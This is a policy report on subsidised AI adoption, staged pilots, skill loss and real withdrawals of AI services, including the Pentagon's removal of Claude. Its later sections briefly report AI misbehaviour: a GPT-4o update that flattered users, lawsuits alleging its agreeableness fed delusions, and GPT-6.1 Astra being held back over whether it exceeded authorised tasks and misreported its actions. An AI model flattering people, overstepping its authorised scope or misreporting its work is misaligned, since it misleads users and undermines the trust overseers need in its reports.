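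Suppose the government in the two-period example gives the service to 10% of people in the first period, and K is 60. If the pilot is certain to reveal any harm, each participant gets 6 and everyone else gets 8, for an average of 7.8. Giving everyone the service at once would yield only 6. But if K is 40, the pilot yields 8.2 and the full launch yields 10, so a pilot is too cautious a choice. The dividing line is again a K of 50. A reliable pilot lets the other 90% learn about any harm without using the service.

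A pilot that misses the harm is worse than it looks, because everyone else then adopts a dangerous service with false confidence. If a full launch always reveals the harm in time, the pilot has to be this reliable to do better:

| Cost of leaving (K) | Chance of revealing the harm that a 10% pilot needs |
|---|---|
| 60 | 89% |
| 80 | 67% |
| 90 or more | 56% |

The harder it is to leave, the less reliable the pilot has to be. These figures assume that leaving costs pilot participants as much as it would cost anyone after a full launch. It will usually cost them less, because most offices still work the old way and can take them back. If it costs them only 20, the 89% falls to 85%.

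Some faults appear only at scale. Criminals may ignore an agent until millions of people use it, and a booking system that handles a thousand agents may collapse under a million. Small pilots can't reveal these faults, so the later stages have to be large. They can still be reversible if the government keeps the alternatives running until each stage is over.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a similar choice for businesses, comparing full deployment of AI with a pilot and with waiting. It finds that a pilot beats waiting only if what the firm learns carries over to the full system and is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, models profits and leaves out harm to others. But the paper also finds that early deployment is safer when a system can absorb later improvements without being rebuilt, and this applies to governments too.

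Although their main results differ, the advocates of speed and of caution both see potential value in trying AI on a limited scale. In an article for Business and Finance, Gans calls for more small-scale experiments with AI, to find harms while they can still be limited. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that trying AI in a few sectors could be worthwhile if early use helps people learn, although they leave that case to future research.

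A staged subsidy works only if somebody can refuse the next stage. Even a pilot can create a constituency that wants it to continue. It helps to set the conditions for expansion beforehand, by law or contract, and to limit how long participants can rely on the free service without a review.

South Korea plans to open its service to all residents on the same day, which should expose rare faults quickly but leaves no comparable group without access. Residents who choose not to use the agent will differ from those who do, perhaps in age or in how often they deal with the state, so slow harms will be hard to detect. If the government had opened the service in a few randomly chosen districts first, it could have compared them with the rest, where residents would have kept using the counters.

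## Experiments on ended subsidies and removed AI assistance

South Korea's launch will leave no comparable group without the service, but a randomized trial creates one. Researchers have run such trials on temporary subsidies and checked who kept using the product after the price rose. Others have given people AI help and then tested them without it. However, the subsidy trials covered nets, fertilizer and pills rather than AI, and many of the AI trials lasted an hour or less.

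### Bed nets and fertilizer

*Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products* (Dupas 2014) reports an experiment with 1,120 households in western Kenya. Each household received a voucher for a new antimalarial bed net, sturdier and more comfortable than the older kinds, at a randomly chosen price between nothing and $3.80, about two days' wages for casual farm work. Almost 98% took the net when it was free, and 7% bought it at $3.80.

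A year later, every household in four of the six areas could buy one of these nets for $2.30. About 14% of households whose first price had been above $0.75 bought one, and the share was about 7 percentage points higher among households whose first price had been $0.75 or less. This difference is only marginally significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 1-point decrease to a 15-point increase. But the comparison probably understates how much people had come to value the nets. A net lasts four or five years, so for most households with a large subsidy this would have been a second net while the first still worked, whereas for most of the others it would have been their first.

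Dupas used a statistical model to separate what people learned by using the net from *anchoring* on the old price. The model estimated that a year's experience raised demand as much as a 30% price cut would have, and it found no detectable effect from anchoring. Many aid workers had expected that people who once got a free net would refuse to pay for one. However, the vouchers stated the full price, which may have kept people from thinking of the net as a free product.

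In Mozambique, the government ran the subsidy. Carter, Laajaj and Yang (2021), in *Subsidies and the African Green Revolution*, followed 514 maize farmers who had entered a lottery for a voucher. The voucher took 73% off a $117 package of fertilizer and improved seed for one season. Only 41% of the winners used their vouchers, mostly because the others could not pay their share, and 12% of the losers got a voucher anyway. The effects below are averages over everyone in each group, whether or not they used a voucher. They are in log units, in which 0.21 means a rise of about 23%. Many farmers used no fertilizer or improved seed, so the figures for those two are better for comparing effects than for reading as percentages.

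| Outcome | Effect of winning, subsidized season | Effect of winning, next two seasons | Effect of knowing two or more winners, next two seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertilizer use | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Improved seed use | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Maize yield | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

Nearly two-fifths of the subsidy's effect on fertilizer use remained after the subsidy ended, but the direct effect on seed use did not clearly persist. Two-thirds of the farmers had not used fertilizer in the ten years before the study, whereas improved seed was already common. The effect therefore lasted better for the input farmers had more to learn about. Some of the lasting gain in yield may have come from nutrients left in the soil.

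The last column best distinguishes learning from lock-in. It gives the effect of discussing agriculture with two or more voucher winners, separately from the effect of winning a voucher. These farmers had seen or heard that fertilizer worked, and switching costs cannot explain why they took it up, because a discount that went to somebody else gave them no investment to protect.

Governments have found it harder to stop such subsidies. Carter and colleagues report that ten African countries started similar programmes after 2003, and that advocates of the new design wanted the subsidies to be temporary. All ten programmes became permanent, and together they cost nearly $1 billion a year. A subsidy can evidently stay in a budget even where its users would keep buying some of the product without it.

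### Deworming pills

In *The Illusion of Sustainability* (2007), Kremer and Miguel found that families in Kenya largely gave up deworming drugs when they had to pay for them. A charity treated children for intestinal worms in 75 primary schools, starting in some schools earlier than others. After two or three years of free treatment in 50 of the schools, half of those, chosen at random, began to charge. The fee averaged a little over $0.30 per child, about a fifth of the cost. In 2001, 75% of households took the drugs where they were free and 19% where they were not. Among families who had to pay, the size of the fee had no detectable effect on whether they took the drugs.

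Most of the benefit of deworming goes to other people, because a treated child spreads fewer worms. The drugs may give the child a stomach ache the same day, while better nutrition takes months to show. Parents seem to have noticed this. For each additional contact they had with a family at a school that started deworming early, their own child was about 3 percentage points less likely to take the drugs, and they were more likely to say the drugs didn't work.

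The trial has no group that had to pay from the start, so it can't show whether the free years made people more or less willing to pay. Dupas suspects that more than 19% would have paid if the drugs had never been free, because using them taught families that they gained little from them. Kremer and Miguel found no significant difference between the effects of two and three free years, although a third year should have made people even less willing to pay if free drugs created a sense of entitlement.

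### Why some use lasts

Economists call a product an *experience good* if people discover its value only by using it. A temporary subsidy for such a product should raise later demand if people had underestimated its value, and lower demand if they had overestimated it. Dupas points out that people also need time to notice the benefit before they next have to pay. A bottle of water disinfectant lasts a household about a month, which is too little time to see whether the children have fewer stomach infections.

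| Product | What people learn from using it | Demand after the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| New bed net | It is more comfortable and sturdier than the old ones | Probably a little higher |
| Fertilizer | The harvest is larger | Higher for at least two seasons |
| One free bottle of water disinfectant | The water tastes of chlorine | No effect on use two years later |
| Deworming pills | Side effects come quickly and benefits slowly | Low wherever there was a fee |

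By this pattern, an AI assistant is more like the net than the pills. Someone who asks it to draft a letter can see within a minute whether it saved them work, and they keep most of the benefit. A year of free use is plenty of time to learn this, so many people would probably keep using AI after a subsidy ended, at least if they could afford to. Those who had expected too much of it would stop.

The harms are much less visible to the user. It is as hard to notice an agent leaking other people's records, or a skill fading over several years, as it is to notice the health benefits of deworming. People could therefore learn accurately from a free trial what AI does for them this week while learning almost nothing about whether it is safe.

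These trials give little support to President Lee's argument that people undervalue free things. Households that got the bed net free were as likely to be using it a year later as those that had paid. The deworming fee drove away most families and reduced the public cost per treated child only from $1.48 to $1.37. People who value AI more than Kenyan parents valued the pills would be harder to deter, but a token charge might still exclude many of the hesitant newcomers the Korean programme is meant to reach.

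None of the three trials shows lock-in. A farmer who stops using fertilizer goes back to the old harvest, and a family without the new net can buy an old one for $1.50. In the earlier inequality, the subsidies changed people's estimate of v, how much better off the product makes them, while s, the cost of leaving, stayed close to zero. They would stop using the product as soon as they learned that its harm exceeded its benefit. AI would be harder to withdraw only if using it also raised s.

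### No such trial for AI

Searches of recent preprints found no trial that randomly offered people a free or discounted AI subscription and followed them after the offer ended. An AI company could easily run one, and some may have done so without publishing the results.

The closest published study began in 2024, when researchers assigned 89 adults to use ChatGPT Plus, Copilot Pro, Gemini Advanced or Pi for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day, while another 60 people carried on as usual. After five weeks, neither group reported greater dependence on AI. Suh, Hadley and Saha surveyed 114 of the participants a year later. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), they reported that people's motives for using AI, particularly managing their feelings, helped predict use that they found difficult to control. The experiment did not vary the price, so it can't show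 what happens when a discount ends.

*Beyond Benchmarks* asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Thirty said they would keep their plan, 15 would move to a cheaper one, 14 would switch to a competitor and ten would stop using AI. Of the 39 who would not keep their plan, 29 would therefore still use AI. But the question was hypothetical and the respondents were already paying, so the results may not hold for someone in Malta who has never paid and whose free year runs out.

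### Two weeks without AI

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI temporarily. About half stopped for 14 days and the rest for one day, while software blocked over thirty assistants. Because participants could not switch to another supplier, the trial tested temporary withdrawal of the technology itself.

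The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they worked each day. That is mildly reassuring, but the trial did not measure output, and people may work the same hours while getting less done. The longer break also made people slightly less lonely. Some of them asked friends or colleagues for help instead of AI. In a nationwide withdrawal, such as Italy's block on ChatGPT, those friends and colleagues would have lost access too.

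Two weeks after the break ended, people who had gone without AI for longer reported using it considerably less than the control group. But the usage records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference. People may misjudge their own habits, or the records may be too few and too variable to show a modest change. Either way, there is no solid evidence that two weeks without AI breaks the habit.

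The participants were also an unusually easy group to withdraw AI from, because to join they had to be willing to go without it for $40 a week. Anyone who would have lost a job or failed a course would presumably have refused, so the results apply best to people who could already manage without AI.

### Lost skill and skill never learned

A low score after AI is removed can mean several things. Suppose a trained clerk writes 20 letters a day and a trainee writes five, and both then start to use AI:

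| What happens | Before AI | With AI | After AI is removed | Similar clerk who never used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk loses only the tool | 20 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| The clerk has lost skill | 20 | 30 | 17 | 20 |
| The trainee never acquired the skill | 5 | 25 | 12 | 20 |

In all three cases, output drops sharply on the day the AI is removed. Only the second clerk has fallen below their old level. The trainee has improved since starting but still can't do the job. A good study needs to compare people with both their own past and a control group, because the first comparison alone would miss the trainee's problem and the second alone would not distinguish lost skill from missed learning.

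After a withdrawal, the second clerk may need only some practice, having done the work before. The trainee needs to learn the work for the first time, and an office full of such trainees may have nobody left to teach it.

### People who learn with AI

Most of the randomized evidence concerns learners. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students unrestricted AI help while they practised mathematics. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) recounts that these students did better in practice than a group without AI, but worse when they then had to work alone. They seem not to have acquired the skill in the first place, because the control group had used the same practice to learn. A second version of the assistant, which supported students through the problem more like a tutor, avoided much of the harm, although some accounts call the improvement large and others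 call it partial.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) similarly found that programmers who had to use an unfamiliar *library*, a package of ready-made code, showed less mastery of it in a later assessment if they had worked with access to AI. How they used the AI also seemed to matter. Because the library was new to them, this too is missed learning rather than lost skill. Software work constantly involves new libraries, so a team could keep all its old abilities and still be unable to maintain last year's code if AI were withdrawn.

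Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three trials with a total of 1,222 people. Some participants could get help with fraction or reading questions from GPT-5, which the researchers had given the fraction answers in advance. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

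| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second trial selected people by their score on a short test taken before the AI was available, and the gap was 6 points instead of 17. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant in the second trial.

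The participants can't have forgotten fractions in ten minutes. Even at the fastest rate of erosion in the models described earlier, with skill halving in three and a half weeks, a quarter of an hour would remove only about 0.03% of it. The shortfall may come from missed practice, since the control group worked through the earlier problems and saw the right answer after each mistake. It may also come from reduced effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. Participants' pay also did not depend on correct answers, so they lost nothing by skipping problems. A tax officer whose job depended on the result might try harder.

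In the second trial, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Their solve rate was also 11 points below their score on the short test, while the control group's had hardly changed. The final problems were harder than the early ones, and practice may have kept the control group level, so the drop may reflect missed practice rather than lost skill. People also chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have been less interested from the start.

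The same difficulty affects a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). Participants who asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, but the ones who asked may have been slower anyway. The study also found that people performed better with AI than they could alone. A ministry that judged its readiness for a withdrawal from productivity figures recorded while its staff were using AI would therefore overestimate how well they could work without it.

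### People who already had the skill

There is less evidence that trained workers fall below their old level, and it is less conclusive. The best-known case is the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Communications of the ACM reports that detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, so doctors found precancerous growths in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000, a drop of about a fifth.

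Unlike most of the learning trials, this study can compare the doctors with their own earlier rate, and since they already knew how to do the work, missed learning is unlikely to explain the fall. But this was not an experiment, and a change in patients, workload or staff could account for some of the fall. The doctors may also have become less attentive rather than less skilled. A doctor who is used to a computer flagging suspicious tissue may look less carefully without it, then start looking carefully again within days. That would be much less serious than a permanent loss of visual judgement.

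Similarly, Suh and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists as showing that quick improvements with AI could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgement. Lambiotte cites older research on other tools, which found that automating flight planning weakened the mental skills it replaced and that heavy use of satellite navigation was associated with poorer spatial memory, even among expert drivers. That association doesn't prove that satellite navigation caused the poorer memory.

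### Studies that found no loss

Other studies found no harm after the AI was removed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also summarizes work by Karny and colleagues (2024), in which people did better with assistance but showed no detectable loss of skill or lasting learning afterwards. These people seem to have lost only the tool, although the study could have missed a small effect.

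*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a similar result from a medical trial in which patients had access to a chatbot that ended right after their appointment. The access caused no lasting change in how the physicians practised, and three to six months later the patients visited doctors about as often as a control group did. The physicians' return to their usual practice suggests that occasional exposure need not create dependence. This is weaker evidence about doctors who use AI with every patient, and the trial did not test skill without AI.

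How an AI explains its suggestions can affect how well people later work without it. Buçinca and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of explanation in a task where people recommended exercises. *Contrastive* explanations, which set one option against another, led to better independent work immediately afterwards than explanations that covered only one option. The study compared two forms of AI help, so it doesn't show that either is better than practising without AI.

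The mixed results may reflect how much of the work people still do themselves. Students who copy an answer practise very little, while those who ask for a hint still have to solve the problem. Having an AI agent complete a whole application would be closer to copying the answer. A resident who needs one certificate a year may have little skill to lose, and a clear form could replace the agent. A caseworker who uses an agent to decide 40 applications a day has much more to lose, as do the people whose applications it decides.

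### How fast do people recover?

None of these studies measured how long people took to regain a skill after AI assistance ended. Liu and colleagues tested their participants immediately and acknowledge that the effect might have disappeared within hours. A trial by Barcaui (2025) found that undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still performed worse later, but it did not measure how quickly they would recover once they started practising again.

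In Lambiotte's model, that speed determines whether a dependent group returns to unaided work. It also determines how long a government would need a fallback. An office that loses a fifth of its output when an agent is withdrawn could cover the gap with overtime if it recovers in two weeks, but it would need extra staff or a very long transition if recovery takes two years.

Short trials are also poor at detecting slow erosion. The table applies the two rates from the earlier models to people who rely on AI for the whole task:

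| Time relying on AI | Skill lost if it halves in 3.5 weeks | Skill lost if it halves in 2.3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.03% | Less than 0.001% |
| 5 weeks | 63% | 3% |
| 1 year | Almost all | 26% |

A five-week trial would easily reveal the fast rate but would probably miss the slow one. If it found no loss, that would rule out the most alarming assumption in the models, but it would not show that a year of free AI is harmless. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that, in tests over several weeks, people's accuracy on new items just after using AI declined, while their accuracy before each session showed no detectable improvement. A decline that appears only right after use could be fatigue or inattention rather than lost skill.

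The free subscriptions now running out in India would allow a much better test. OpenAI could extend the offer for a random sample of users, let it end for the rest, and compare how many people in each group pay, move to another supplier or stop using AI. To measure dependence, researchers would need to test volunteers from both groups on familiar tasks without AI, on the first day and again over the following months. They would also need a group of people who had never relied on AI, and scores from before the free year began. Few programmes have collected such scores. South Korea could still do so before 15 December, at least for a sample of the residents due to get an agent.

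## Cases in which people or institutions lost an AI service

The people who gave up AI for two weeks had volunteered and knew when they would get it back. Outside experiments, people have mostly lost AI services because a government or supplier decided for them. The best documented case is the Pentagon's removal of Claude, which took a little over seven months in 2026.

### The order to remove Claude

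The removal was a supplier withdrawal that arose from a dispute over permitted uses, not a fault in the software. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

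Fear of dependence made the dispute worse. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir, the data company through which the military ran Claude, whether the forces had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, took it as a warning that the software might fail or refuse a request during the next operation. Claude was then the only AI model cleared for classified work. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* that Michael told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the department depended on one supplier and had no alternative.

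On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, or by 1 September.

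### Resistance and gloomy estimates

Many users did not want to stop using Claude. Air Force Times reported in March that some staff were delaying the change because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. Developers were unhappy about losing agents they had made to search large amounts of data. One contractor considered Claude the best model available and said xAI's Grok often gave different answers to the same question.

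Others delayed because they thought the order would not last. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Like Dixit's loss-making firms, these users had reason to wait while a reversal seemed likely. An order to withdraw an AI agent works less well if users expect the government to reverse it.

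The forecasts varied widely. Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Two people familiar with Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, said it used many prompts and workflows that engineers had built with Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software.

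In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said that installing a different model was simple. But Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, expected the work around the model to take much longer, because staff would have to remove each integration separately and every replacement would need security approval. She said even installing Microsoft Office takes months at the Pentagon.

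### How long it took

In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month to begin moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some parts of the military then set their own deadlines. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to remove everything made by Anthropic by 1 September, as TechNews (2026, in Chinese) reported in *US Air Force Orders Full Removal of Anthropic*.

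On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or the amount of work. On 5 October, 220 days after the president's order, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to *Claude Ousted* (Jung, 2026, in Korean).

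| Deadline or estimate | Time allowed | Compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|
| President's order of 27 February | 6 months | About five weeks late |
| Removal memo of 5 March | 180 days | About five weeks late |
| Contractor's estimate for certifying a replacement system | 12 to 18 months | 5 to 11 months faster |

The contractor's estimate may still have been right, because Saunders was describing the approval of a new system, while the Pentagon could often put a new model into a system it already used. The Pentagon had also started early on the replacements. Within hours of the February order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified networks.

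Michael said on 10 September that the hardest part, the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems, had all moved "months ago". But several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran, according to Wu (2026, in Chinese) in *US Defense Department 'Completely Stops Using' Claude*. Wu describes the software as the military's main intelligence and data systems, which sort satellite and drone images and help identify targets. That sounds like Maven, though Wu does not name it.

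Both accounts could be true if Maven had changed its main model while some older workflows still sent requests to Claude, or if the BBC's sources meant a different system. Michael had an interest in describing the move as quick and easy, and the BBC's sources were anonymous. The safest conclusion is that the Pentagon replaced most of its use of Claude in about six months and needed another month or so for the rest. Anyone planning a rollback should not assume that a system has stopped using a model just because its default has changed.

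### The courts and the timetable

Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. The judge in California suspended the orders on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. In the other case, which concerned a different law, a federal appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the risk designation (the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). When the California judge ruled for Anthropic, Michael replied that the designation still stood (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, 2026).

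On 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, 17 former officials asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would let any administration punish a contractor that fell out of favour (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026).

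None of these rulings could have made the Pentagon keep Claude. The California judge said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and nearly all the classified work had moved by the time of the September decision. The lawsuits mattered more to contractors, who needed to know whether they could still use Claude for anything. The lawsuits probably also encouraged the people waiting for a reversal.

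### Why it was possible

The Pentagon had alternatives to Claude. OpenAI, xAI and Google all wanted the work, and officials could bring in their models while Claude was still running. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Michael later said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. He was defending his own decision, but if he is even partly right, the military lost little in quality by switching.

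Withdrawal was also easier because one person could order it. In the earlier example, two departments using a faulty agent each waited for the other to leave first. Hegseth could set one date for everybody, and staff complied partly because, as one official told Air Force Times, nobody wanted to "end their career over this". A government has no such authority over households or most private firms.

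The California court found that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once the government had installed it, so the Pentagon could keep using Claude for as long as the transition took. Anthropic had also offered several times to help with it. A customer whose AI runs on the supplier's own computers would be in a weaker position, because an angry or bankrupt supplier could end the service the same day.

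The kind of software also affected how hard it was to remove. Kahn described the Pentagon's Claude as closer to a chatbot than to an agent. It sat on top of existing programs, summarized information, and had no connection to weapons. An agent that places orders, moves money and holds its own passwords would have left more unfinished work. Nobody had to replace any hardware, whereas telephone companies had to remove Huawei's equipment.

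Contractors that already used several suppliers expected the least trouble. In the first week, Lockheed Martin predicted "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single language model (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*). Smaller firms also moved quickly. One investor said that ten defence start-ups in his portfolio had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it (Capital Brief, *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*).

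### What it cost

Some employees went back to doing by hand what Claude had done for them. One official told Air Force Times that staff were searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel. Palantir had to pay engineers to rebuild software that already worked, and users had to learn a new model's weaknesses. Kahn was particularly worried that people who had learned to look for Claude's mistakes might miss the different mistakes its replacement made, and that a rollback could therefore briefly make the work less safe.

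The dispute also hurt companies that had done nothing to cause it. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced cancelled contracts and disrupted work, and did not know what to do about products already made with Claude. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The supplier bears that loss, so it is not a switching cost, but a government may hesitate to withdraw a faulty AI if it expects a loss that large to lead to a lawsuit.

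A Pentagon official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official was comparing a commercial product with a restricted government portal, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. Those restrictions probably explain most of the gap, so the figure is a poor measure of the time lost by removing Claude.

The Pentagon was a paying customer with an agreement worth up to $200 million, so its experience isn't evidence of what a low price does. Michael said Claude had a strong position because Anthropic had stationed its own engineers with the military to fit the software into the military's work, and its rivals had not tried as hard. Free help with integration may make switching harder than a free subscription does, because a cheap chatbot that isn't connected to other systems is easy to drop.

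### Seven months with a declared threat

Officials called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security in March and were still using its model in a war months later. The military may have been too dependent on Claude to stop sooner, even for a serious risk, or officials may not have believed the risk was real. The California judge took the second view, pointing out that Michael wrote to Anthropic on 4 March, a day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The judge also cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

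If the second explanation is right, the Pentagon could have removed the model in less than seven months. It would presumably have acted much sooner if the model had been passing secrets to an enemy, even if that disrupted the work. But a dangerous fault would not allow six months of overlap. A rollback for safety would either leave people exposed to the fault while the replacement was being prepared or leave them without a model for a while.

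The civilian agencies had no transition period and cut access within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it on 3 March, and Treasury staff had lost access by the end of that week. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so the department was still identifying what relied on Claude while it was cutting access.

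These agencies could get Claude for $1 under the OneGov programme, so their case is closer to the subsidized adoption that Korea and India are trying. Their quick exit suggests that they depended little on Claude after about six months at that price. But the court listed only when each agency cut access, not how its work fared afterwards, and losing a tool can affect a ministry's work for a year.

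### GPT-4o removed three times

OpenAI has withdrawn versions of a single model, GPT-4o, on three occasions.

| Date | What OpenAI removed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | An update that had made the model flatter its users | The earlier version was back within days |
| August 2025 | The model itself, on the day GPT-5 launched | OpenAI restored it for paying users within days |
| February 2026 | The model again, after two weeks' notice | The retirement went ahead |

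The April case is a true rollback because OpenAI was responding to a problem discovered after release. It released the update on 25 April and began restoring the old version three days later, after users complained that ChatGPT was praising bad ideas. Few users had time to get used to the flattering version, and its replacement was a model they already knew.

In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a model it considered better, without warning users of the ChatGPT app. Some complained that their prompts no longer worked as before. Others had come to treat GPT-4o as a friend and described the change as a bereavement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that removing it so suddenly had been a mistake. Business customers who reached the model through their own software kept it, so most of the protest came from individuals. Switching should have taken them almost no effort, since they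 kept the same app and account and got a newer model. But they lost GPT-4o's particular manner of speaking, which no export tool can transfer.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement in January 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure understates the attachment, because only paying customers could choose it. If one user in 20 pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the option. Still, nearly everybody had moved to other models in the six months between the two removals, and the remaining users could not persuade OpenAI to change its mind again.

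Families had by then sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o's warmth and readiness to agree had deepened users' delusions or encouraged suicide. People who enjoyed those same qualities most wanted to keep the model. In the earlier inequality, such a user puts a high value on v, the benefit of staying, and doesn't recognize h, the harm. A supplier that waits for users to ask for a withdrawal may therefore be slowest to withdraw the services that do the most harm.

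### A model that nobody had yet

In September 2026, OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). The concerns were whether the model stayed within the tasks users had authorized and accurately reported what it had done. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that such flaws could be serious in a system with access to people's real data and accounts.

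OpenAI found flaws in GPT-6.1 Astra and held it back before anyone had built on it, so no one had to be moved to another model. Users missed an improvement but kept the models they had. If OpenAI had found the same flaws six months after release, it would have had to deal with companies whose agents were running on the model, and perhaps with people who preferred its personality. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which is much easier than recalling one.

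The decision was voluntary, and Barez argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's own process. Testing before release also can't replace the ability to withdraw a model later because, as he points out, tests cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation.

### Blocks on services already in use

Governments have occasionally blocked a single AI service that people were already using. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexualized images of real women and children. Both restored access within about three weeks, after X, the social network that hosts Grok, promised stronger safeguards. Rival chatbots stayed available, so few people were left without AI.

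South Korea took a milder step in February 2025, when its privacy regulator had the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek removed from the country's app stores for about two months because of how the company handled personal data. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, so, as in Arthur's model, the measure stopped only new adopters. That may have been proportionate for a privacy problem in a fairly new app. But if the Korean government found a dangerous fault in one of its own agents, the same approach would protect potential new users and leave existing users at risk.

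### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy came closest to withdrawing the technology itself. On 31 March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing a data leak, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal information, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored access on 28 April with new privacy notices and an age check. ChatGPT was four months old at the time and had few good rivals.

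The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effects of Italy's ChatGPT block in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians searched more for ways around internet restrictions and more often used Tor, software that hides a user's location.

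Programmers may have recovered because they soon managed without ChatGPT or got it back. Kreitmeir and Raschky favour the second explanation and see the two-day drop as the time people needed to get around the block. If they are right, most of these users lost AI for less than a week, and the block provides very little evidence about dependence.

Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), makes the 50% figure look less reliable. In a study of over 36,000 users, they found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Beginners may have been spending time on poor suggestions from the early ChatGPT. Since today's models write far better code, a block now would probably hurt both groups more.

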